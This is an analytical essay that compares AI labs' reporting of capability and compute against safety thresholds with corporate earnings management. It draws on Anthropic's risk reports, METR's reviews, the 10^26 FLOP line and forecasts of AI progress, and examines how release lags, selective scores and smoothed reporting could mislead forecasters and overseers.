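The closest comparison in business may be companies that stay small to avoid regulation. Many French labour laws apply once a company has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an excess of companies just below that size. Some may have under-reported their staff, but a company can also stay below the threshold by not hiring. Similarly, a lab can report a lower figure for its model or build a smaller one.

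### Anthropic's doubling threshold

The best-documented AI case concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for a threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the acceleration must be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

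Anthropic treats this threshold as an early warning. According to passages from the August risk report that Mowshowitz reproduces, the company worries most about a later stage, in which AI that improves AI produces a thousandfold to ten-billion-fold effective scale-up within a year. A doubling of the pace doesn't mean that stage has begun.

Reaching the threshold would still matter, because Anthropic planned to have several expensive protections ready by then. It wanted to finish ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats. It also planned to test its models' alignment more systematically and to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards. If it reached the threshold before finishing this work, it would have fallen short of its own plan.

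*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version of the August report as saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

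METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

### How far below 2 is 1.97?

An estimate of 1.97 is below 2, but it's too close to show which side of the line the true figure is on. Suppose the estimate is unbiased and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.3. Anthropic has not published a standard error for this figure, so 0.3 is only an assumption. The chance that the true acceleration is above 2 is then

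$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{2-1.97}{0.3}\right)=1-\Phi(0.1)\approx 0.46$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative probability, as before. The next table tries other standard errors, and also an estimate of 1.85 in case Anthropic was right that its figure was probably too high.

| Standard error | Chance of being above 2 if the estimate is 1.97 | Chance if the estimate is 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 7% |
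| 0.3 | 46% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 38% |

With a standard error of 0.3, Anthropic would need an estimate of about 1.5 to be 95% sure that it was below the line. Its public wording fairly described its best guess but understated its uncertainty. Anthropic did say publicly that it was less confident than before, but that is a weaker statement than saying it might already be over the line.

Whether an estimate of 1.97 would require Anthropic to act depends on the burden of proof. It would if Anthropic had to act unless it could show that it was below 2, but not if it had to act only once the evidence showed that it was above 2. The first rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary security work, while a missed warning could do much more harm.

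Anthropic also has some discretion over the estimate, because it depends on how fast progress was before AI contributed much to it. In an earlier analysis for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted its trend line to only eight models and got a slope of about 13.6 points a year on its capability index, according to a quotation in the comments on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*. Suppose progress is now 27 points a year. The acceleration is 1.99 with a baseline of 13.6, but 2.14 with a baseline of 12.6 and 1.85 with one of 14.6, and eight models are too few to rule out either of those baselines.

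The estimate also depends on which recent models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it rises from about 1.7 in the system card for a Haiku model to about 1.9 in METR's separate assessment, once METR includes more internal models. The earlier system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. These figures may not all measure the same thing, and "at least 1.5" doesn't exclude 2. dprkay shows that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits METR's chart quite well.

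The second condition gives Anthropic further discretion. According to Mowshowitz, the company believes that AI did not cause the jump in capability with Mythos. A jump that AI did not cause can raise the measured pace above 2 without meeting the threshold. But the policy requires only that AI is a plausible cause, which makes it harder for Anthropic to dismiss an acceleration just because its cause is uncertain.

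### Was Anthropic trying to stay under?

Several facts count against the idea that Anthropic was trying to hide how close it was. It gave METR the private version of the report and let METR publish its disagreement. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported. Mowshowitz adds that it also retroactively revised its February assessment of that risk to "low".

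In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. This warning was stronger than the one in August. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has read METR's findings and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The change from "not yet" to "may imminently" could reflect three more months of progress. It also fits what each audience would want to hear. A risk report is more reassuring if the company is below the line, while investors may welcome faster progress and can sue if the company leaves out an important risk. We would expect the same wording under either explanation, so the change on its own is weak evidence that the company is managing how its progress looks.

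The strongest evidence that Anthropic used its discretion is the difference between the two versions of the August report. Anthropic told METR that it might be above the line, but gave the public only the more favourable part of that judgement. Outsiders can't examine the question much further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

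### The staff survey in the February report

METR had already criticised the evidence in Anthropic's previous risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model scored near the maximum on most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

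The lowest answer employees could give was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR points out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that this answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, Anthropic couldn't have concluded that the risk was very low.

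The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling "out or in" ASL-4, the level at which its policy then required stronger protections. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both problems minor, but they could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

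Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had meant an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. The missing answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" came from one of these five.

Checking only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one in five answers, high or low, was a misunderstanding. Rechecking the five high answers would change about one of them, leaving four. Rechecking the other 11 as well would turn about two low answers into high ones, for a total of about six. Accountants would have a similar problem if they rechecked only the estimates that reduced profit.

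METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that the risk was very low, partly because people had used the model for months without any credible report that it could automate research. But it objected that the report's evidence didn't support its conclusion. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and a lower option such as "<1% chance".

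Each of the survey choices METR criticised made it easier for Anthropic to stay below the threshold, and the most consequential, the 50% option, would have been easy to change. Anthropic may still have chosen the categories without much thought, since companies often write bad survey questions.

### Training compute and the 10²⁶ line

A threshold for training compute looks harder to manage, because a lab can count the arithmetic operations it used to train a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A developer must publish safety information before releasing such a model and report serious incidents involving one. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

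On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Kaplan. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the totals include reinforcement learning, the second stage of training.

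The word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above the 10²⁶ line, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic may therefore have kept its smaller models below that line while its largest ones exceeded it.

The main innocent explanation is that training has become more efficient. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, training a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year ago now takes about 8 × 10²⁵. A lab can therefore fall below the threshold without trying to, even if its model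 is as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to catch.

Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be "much bigger" (quoted in Willison, March 2025). That prediction may still have been accurate, since a model can be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and remain below 10²⁶ FLOP.

A lab that wanted to stay under the line could train on slightly less text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 35 trillion tokens, would therefore take 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations. Leaving out 5% of the text would bring it just under the 10²⁶ line, probably with very little effect on the model.

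A lab could also train a large model above the threshold and use its outputs to teach a smaller one. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later changes to a model, but it's less clear whether the large model's training would count towards the small model's total. Labs already train small models this way because they're cheaper to run, so outsiders couldn't tell whether avoiding the law was part of the reason.

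If labs were sizing models to stay under the legal threshold, we would expect a cluster of models just below 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has not published each model's total, but backslashN quotes it as saying that many of its models used "considerably less" than that. This suggests that efficiency and cost, not the law, determined their size.

According to IT之家, Anthropic has also argued since June for a stricter threshold, which would cover large developers' models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A lab that was shrinking its models to escape a rule would have little reason to ask for a threshold ten times lower.

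McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figures had a competitive downside, which is why labs usually keep them secret. But the disclosure also helps Anthropic as a newly listed company, because investors learn that it gets more from its computing power than they had assumed. The figures also support Anthropic's argument that lawmakers should regulate capability and the pace of research as well as the size of training runs.

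### Moving the line

A lab that set its own threshold in a voluntary safety policy can also change it without anyone's permission. By contrast, a company that is about to break the terms of a bank loan can ask for new ones, but the bank has to agree and often charges for the change.

The *Risk Report* for August lists two thresholds Anthropic had updated since its previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new wording on research harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, which now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He thought such substitution was a reasonable main scenario, but feared Anthropic would overlook other ways a model could help people develop these weapons.

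The question about replacing researchers had also become more demanding. In February, Anthropic asked its staff whether a model could replace one entry-level researcher. In August, it argued that no model could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers. By then, according to Mowshowitz, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic would have found it much harder to answer no to the February question.

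Good arguments support the change. In its review of the February report, METR had objected that AI could greatly accelerate progress without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. The doubling threshold covers that possibility. Anthropic is also concerned about runaway progress, which makes the overall pace a more relevant measure than one junior job.

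The August report also included CoBench, a more precise test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's research staff. The model has to diagnose what caused problems that Anthropic's staff had solved in the past. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2's score is well below that, so this doesn't look like a case of reporting just below a threshold.

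But Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. If, for example, that removed 30 problems out of 100 and Model 2 could solve all 30, Model 2 would have scored about 74% on the full set. Removing easy problems is sensible because they no longer distinguish good models, and Anthropic presumably set the 85% line with the harder set in mind. Still, a score and its threshold have to refer to the same test.

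In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. It stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks and said it would handle it through its usage rules and its guidance on model behaviour. It also said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. This rule can let the least careful lab lower the standard for the others, though the reason for it is understandable, because one lab's caution achieves less if a rival releases something equally dangerous.

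Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the lab will rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects labs to act when a model is obviously dangerous, even if it hasn't technically crossed a threshold. He accepts that labs sometimes need to relax a rule, but wants them to have a much stronger reason when a model is about to trigger that rule.

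Accountants have a partial remedy for this problem. When a company changes an accounting policy, it generally has to recalculate earlier results under the new policy so that readers can compare them. A lab could similarly report its latest model against both the old threshold and the new one. The change would look harmless if the model passed under both, but if it passed only under the new one, readers would know to look closely at the reasons for the change.

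### Why a few dozen models are too few

There are too few models to settle this with Burgstahler and Dichev's test. The earlier example had 10,000 companies and a test statistic of −4.4. With 40 models in the same proportions, the statistic would be −0.28. Even if no lab had managed its results, we would expect only about 0.9 models in the interval next to the line, and there would be a 41% chance of finding none.

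A wider interval doesn't help much. Suppose six labs have each released six models, and six of the 36 have results close to a safety line. If labs don't manage their results, about three should fall on each side. At least five of the six would fall below the line by chance 11% of the time. Only six out of six, which has a 1.6% probability, would be statistically significant by the usual standard.

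Suppose that labs manage their results, and that a third of those that would have landed just above the line end up below it. That share is within the range Burgstahler and Dichev estimated for companies with small losses. Each result near the line then has a two-thirds chance of being below it. All six would be below it only 9% of the time, so the test would miss the management 91% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 54 results near the line, or more than 300 models in total.

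More models wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, because labs set different thresholds and measure them in different ways. A lab whose models keep improving may also approach a given threshold only once, whereas a company can come close to zero profit in any year. Degeorge and colleagues also checked later results, since a company that has shifted future profits into the current year tends to report disappointing profits the next. That check doesn't work for labs, because a lab just below a capability threshold will probably cross it soon, whether or not it reported honestly.

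Compute would best suit such a test, because 10²⁶ operations means the same thing at every lab. If labs published their totals, researchers could compare the number of models between, say, 0.8 and 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations with the number just above the line. For the other thresholds, comparing a lab's private estimate with its public statement is far more informative than any chart. METR used a single such comparison to show that "not yet by a factor of 2" had meant "just below two, and plausibly above".

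## What does managed reporting do to outside forecasts?

Most outside forecasts of AI progress start from a chart of models' scores against their release dates. Forecasters draw a line or curve through the points and extend it. They can plot only the models that labs have released or described, and labs measured some of the scores themselves. A lab that shifts a date or a score therefore also shifts the forecast.

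### How forecasters fit a trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a careful example. Its default method keeps only the models that beat every earlier release. It fits eight curves to the early releases, from a straight line to a curve that goes to infinity on a particular date. It judges each curve by how well it predicts the scores of the following six months, rather than by how closely it fits the earlier ones. It then adds one more release and repeats the test.

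Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines described the trend best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. Progress didn't speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and labs haven't focused on training models for those conditions. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on the ECI became 90% faster in April 2024.

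Even the frequency of releases can affect such a chart. Suppose AI improves steadily by 14 index points a year and a forecaster records the best available model each day. If labs release every six months, the record averages 3.5 points below the true level, because it stays flat between releases. If they switch to monthly releases, the shortfall drops to 0.6 points, and progress seems to speed up during the switch. Epoch AI guards against this by also drawing straight lines between releases, and reaches the same broad conclusions.

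### What a delay does to the slope

Let $C(t)$ be the capability of a lab's best internal model, which improves by $g$ points a year, and let $L(t)$ be the lag in years before the public gets a model that good. The best released model then has a capability of

$$R(t) = C(t-L(t)) = C(0) + g\,(t - L(t))$$

and the public trend has a slope of

$$g\left(1-\frac{dL}{dt}\right)$$

A constant lag lowers the whole line but leaves its slope alone. A growing lag flattens it, and a shrinking one makes it steeper.

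| Release lag over one year | Internal gain | Public gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 6 months | 14 points | 14 points |
| Grows from 3 to 6 months | 14 points | 10.5 points |
| Shrinks from 6 to 3 months | 14 points | 17.5 points |
| Grows from 3 to 9 months | 28 points | 14 points |

The last row shows that a lab could completely hide a doubling in its pace of progress, but only if what it made public fell another six months behind its best model every year.

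The error grows when a forecaster extrapolates the trend in released models. Suppose the lag has grown from three months to six over the past year, and the forecaster wants to know when AI will be 42 points better than today's best internal model. At 14 points a year, the lab will get there in three years. The best released model is 7 points further back and improving at 10.5 points a year, so the forecaster predicts four years and eight months. If the lag keeps growing at the same rate, that is when the public will get such a model, but the lab will have had one for 20 months. The lab's date is the one that matters if the danger comes from what a lab does with its own models.

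Kaplan's figures for Anthropic give a real example, though over a short period. Between August and November 2026, the best released Claude model's score on Anthropic's index rose by 4.8 points, while the best internal model's score rose by 10.5. Anyone who fitted a line to the released models would have estimated less than half the internal rate of progress.

By the same formula, labs could have produced Epoch AI's 90% acceleration just by releasing models sooner only if the lag had shrunk by 0.9 years every year. Over the two years in Epoch's comparison, that comes to almost 22 months, so the labs would have needed models nearly two years ahead of what the public had in early 2024. That is very hard to believe, so most of the measured acceleration must have come from something else.

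### Selected scores and smoothed gains

A lab that always reports its best run doesn't change the slope of its score trend, but one that starts doing so partway through makes the slope steeper. If reported scores are $s$ points too high from the middle of a $T$-year period onward, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced releases is too steep by $1.5s/T$ points a year. With $s = 2$ and $T = 2$, a true pace of 14 points a year looks like 15.5.

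Forecasters who keep only record-breaking models also tend to pick scores that are too high by chance. Suppose each index score has a standard error of 2 points, which is close to what Epoch's published intervals imply for the best models. If two labs release equally good models, the higher score will be 1.1 points too high on average. With six labs, the highest score will be 2.5 points too high on average. The record can therefore rise just because more labs are competing.

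Smoothing makes forecasters too confident. Suppose a lab's true gains average 3.5 points a quarter with a standard deviation of 3. After eight quarters, the standard error of the annual pace is 4.2 points, so the data fit a pace of about 5.5 to 22.5 points a year. If the lab holds back part of its gains in good quarters and reports them later, the total stays the same, but the standard deviation of its public gains might fall to 1. The forecaster would then calculate a range of about 11 to 17, even though the research is no more predictable.

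Managed reporting also hides turning points. If the internal pace doubles from 3.5 to 7 points a quarter, the lab could raise its public gains by half a point each quarter, to 4, 4.5, 5 and so on. After two quarters, the internal model would be 7 points above the old trend, but the released model would be only 1.5 points above it, which is less than the standard error of a single score. Public gains would reach 7 points a quarter in the seventh quarter, and by then the lab would be holding back 10.5 points.

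### Can smoothing make forecasts better?

Some accounting research suggests that smoothing can help outsiders. In *Does Income Smoothing Improve Earnings Informativeness?*, Tucker and Zarowin (2006) asked whether investors can better predict a company's future profits when its managers smooth current profits.

Tucker and Zarowin first estimated how much of each company's profit came from discretionary accruals, the part of its accruals that its sales, equipment and profitability don't explain. They subtracted this from reported profit to estimate profit before smoothing. If discretionary accruals tend to rise when profit before smoothing falls, the managers are probably smoothing. Tucker and Zarowin measured the correlation between changes in the two over five years and ranked companies by this correlation within each industry.

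They then looked at share prices, using the regression

$$R_t = b_0 + b_1X_{t-1} + b_2X_t + b_3X_{t3} + b_4R_{t3} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $R_t$ is this year's return on the shares, $X_t$ is this year's profit and $X_{t3}$ is the total profit of the next three years. The return over those three years, $R_{t3}$, adjusts for later surprises that investors couldn't have foreseen. A large $b_3$ means that today's share price already reflects much of the profit to come. Tucker and Zarowin let the coefficients vary with a company's smoothing rank and found that $b_3$ was larger for companies that smoothed more. The result held after they controlled for size, growth and how much future profits varied.

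The smoothing measure can indicate smoothing where there is none. If the estimate of discretionary accruals is $1 million too high, the estimate of underlying profit is $1 million too low, and this error alone makes the correlation between them more negative, which is the sign of smoothing. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which only about a quarter of executives thought smoothing clarified true performance. But managers can reveal information without intending to, since they have to guess next year's profit to decide how much of this year's to save.

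Smoothing helps forecasters when it removes swings that won't last. A company that sells a factory won't sell it again the next year, so including the gain in its earnings would mislead anyone who extended the trend. The closest case in AI is a lucky benchmark run. A lab that reports the average of ten runs gives forecasters a better guide to the next model.

Gains in capability are different because they last. When a lab finds a better training method, its later models keep the benefit, so forecasters need to know about the jump. Holding back part of it could still help them if the lab releases improvements at a pace it knows it can sustain. A lab that expects a weak year after a strong one might release a 6-point gain in each, and outsiders who saw the first gain and predicted another 6 points would be right.

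A smoothed series of releases is easier to extend, so forecasts of released models can get more accurate while forecasts of what the lab has internally get worse. An AI version of Tucker and Zarowin's test would have to check predictions against internal models, which only the labs and a few evaluators can see.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR has had the best outside look so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic let them use its models for free but didn't pay them. They didn't have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's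 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

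The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. When METR varied the analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two possible reasons for the difference.

One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later models seem to have improved more than they did. In that case, 1.4 might be closer to the true figure. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If so, the rivals' scores overstate how capable AI already was in 2024 and 2025, and the combined series understates the acceleration since. Both explanations depend on how labs measured or trained their models, so even an evaluator with eleven weeks of access couldn't fully separate the effects of measurement from real progress.

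METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for thinking AI was now the main cause are also missing. So the index that METR could discuss publicly is not the evidence it relied on most. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

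The redactions are a better reason for forecasters to lower their confidence in METR's central estimate somewhat than to raise the estimate itself. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the one it could publish, which is plausible, but METR saw everything and still settled on about two.

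### The Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview was an earlier example of how much a trend can depend on one model. When Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, it scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. Those models had improved by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic estimated the acceleration by fitting two lines that met at a chosen model. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 by only two months, so if Anthropic had waited another two months to announce it, the apparent pace since Opus 4.6 would have roughly halved.

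Nine days later, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was about 1.0 point above the old line and within the error bars. Because Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release, a forecaster who counted only generally available models would have seen no acceleration, while one who counted announced models could have concluded that progress had sped up fourfold.

Both conclusions turned out to be wrong within the year. Progress came nowhere near 67 points a year, but it didn't return to the old pace either. METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the one Anthropic got with the break at Opus 4.5. Opus 4.7 was a poor test of the frontier because Mythos belonged to a larger class of model. A lab's smaller model can stay on its usual trend in the same year that the lab builds a much more capable larger one.

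The larger size could also reflect a one-time jump. If two fitted lines have to meet at the break, a jump just after it makes the second line steeper, which looks like a faster pace. A jump of $s$ points adds about $1.5s/T$ to the slope over the next $T$ years. If the old pace is 15.5 points a year and the true acceleration is 1.6 times, a 3-point jump makes it look like 1.9 times after one year.

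dprkay tried versions of this on METR's chart. Allowing for a jump and then waiting ten weeks for Mythos to affect the research gives an acceleration of 1.69. dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. The difficulty with a jump is explaining it, since METR is confident that compute didn't start growing faster. dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the normal trend for compute while Opus 4.7 was below it.

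### Smooth on which scale?

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which measure the chart plots. Suppose each of a lab's next three models scores exactly 5 points higher on the ECI than the one before, and that 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, as they roughly did when Epoch launched the index. The last column uses Epoch's formula for ARC-AGI.

| Model | Capability index | Time horizon | ARC-AGI score |
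|---|---|---|---|
| A | 145 | 4 hours | 48% |
| B | 150 | 8 hours | 72% |
| C | 155 | 16 hours | 88% |
| D | 160 | 32 hours | 96% |

Progress is steady on the index, speeds up when measured in hours, and slows down on the benchmark, so anyone who claims that a lab smooths its progress has to say which scale they mean. Equal steps on the index might come from careful management, or just from the index turning this kind of growth into a straight line.

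dprkay suggests that the way benchmarks are designed could also pull index scores towards a straight line. Researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current and upcoming models, and replace them once models do too well. If AI progress sped up and the new benchmarks covered a wider range of ability, each new model's score on them would still rise by about the usual amount. The formula behind the ECI can correct for this only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Designing tests for current models could also affect time horizons, so agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems.

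Measurement is also getting harder at the top of the scale. In January 2026, when the best measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate. A lab could therefore have held back a year's progress without outsiders being able to tell from this measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the problem was getting worse (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

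### How forecasters reacted to the inside evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply within a week of METR's report. The group predicts when AI will become a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a leading company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported little change. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this point soonest of the group, gave only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

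On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all gave 2027 as the most likely year for it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7). Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given this a chance of under 4%. They name METR's report as the largest single reason for the change.

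The group checked its result with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These checks are not fully independent, because at least two rely on information from inside labs. One extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated. Another extends staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge may be too optimistic. Forecasters who use inside evidence to avoid the bias in release dates therefore rely more on what labs choose to tell them. Like the loss curves, this evidence supported Anthropic's case for a slowdown.

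A small error in the estimated pace of progress also becomes a large error in the estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers' work, as Cotra's reasoning shows. Capability comes from better algorithms as well as more compute. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't changed, AI has to make the labour nine times as fast, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. If the overall pace is instead 1.4 times what it was, which is METR's estimate for all developers, algorithms have to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour has to be about 3.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits a doubled pace much better,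 but people often judge their own productivity poorly.

Some forecasters weren't surprised. Mowshowitz made only a minor update because people inside the labs had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to very fast progress. He also argues that the internal models settle whether Mythos was a single step in an otherwise unchanged pace. That claim was possible with public models alone, but the internal ones made it hard to maintain. If release delays explain the whole rise in the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, the lag grew by about five and a half weeks in a year. METR's interval is wide enough that the rise could also be noise.

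nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic only got OpenAI's boost from reinforcement learning a year late, points to the trend for the whole industry. The frontier appeared to accelerate in 2024 because OpenAI did, and OpenAI then held the lead until Anthropic caught up. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did, as it would be if a second doubling had followed the first. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should now continue in a straight line at the new pace. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. Another year of scores could distinguish the two, provided that the release lag stays the same or forecasters know how it has changed.

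### What forecasters can correct themselves

The simplest correction is to add back the lag between internal and released models. Suppose released models improve by 14 points a year, and a forecaster thinks the lag is one to six months and has grown by up to three months in the past year. Internal models would then be improving by 14 to 18.7 points a year, and the best one would be about 1 to 9 points ahead of the best released model. These ranges are wide, but publishing them is more accurate than assuming no lag. When a lab discloses the date of an internal model, as Anthropic now has, forecasters can plot the model at that date instead of its release date.

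Forecasters can also refit the trend without the scores that labs supplied. If the slope barely changes, selective reporting probably isn't driving the trend. Testing old and new models with the same harness would do more, because it would also reveal a change in settings partway through the series. Where this isn't possible, forecasters can leave out each model in turn to show how much the result depends on any one of them, as Epoch AI does when it compares its curves. In April 2026, leaving out Mythos Preview would have removed the whole apparent jump.

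Forecasters can also use figures that are harder for a lab to manage, such as revenue. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added revenue to their August forecast because they doubted that time horizons were a good guide to when AI could take over coding. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. A model adds to this revenue only if customers pay for it, and auditors check the revenue of listed companies.

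But revenue doesn't reflect models a lab hasn't released, and the combined revenue of several companies can grow faster each year even when no single company's growth rate has risen. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion in revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Forecasters should therefore fit a separate trend for each company, for revenue as well as for capability.

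## What does managed reporting hide from safety oversight, and which rules would limit it?

A forecaster who misses a jump in AI progress can correct the chart a few months later, but the people who oversee AI labs, such as regulators, outside evaluators and the labs' own boards, may be unable to repair any damage done in those months. A trend line is also less useful to them than knowing what a lab's most dangerous model can do, what the lab uses it for, and how much it speeds up the lab's research.

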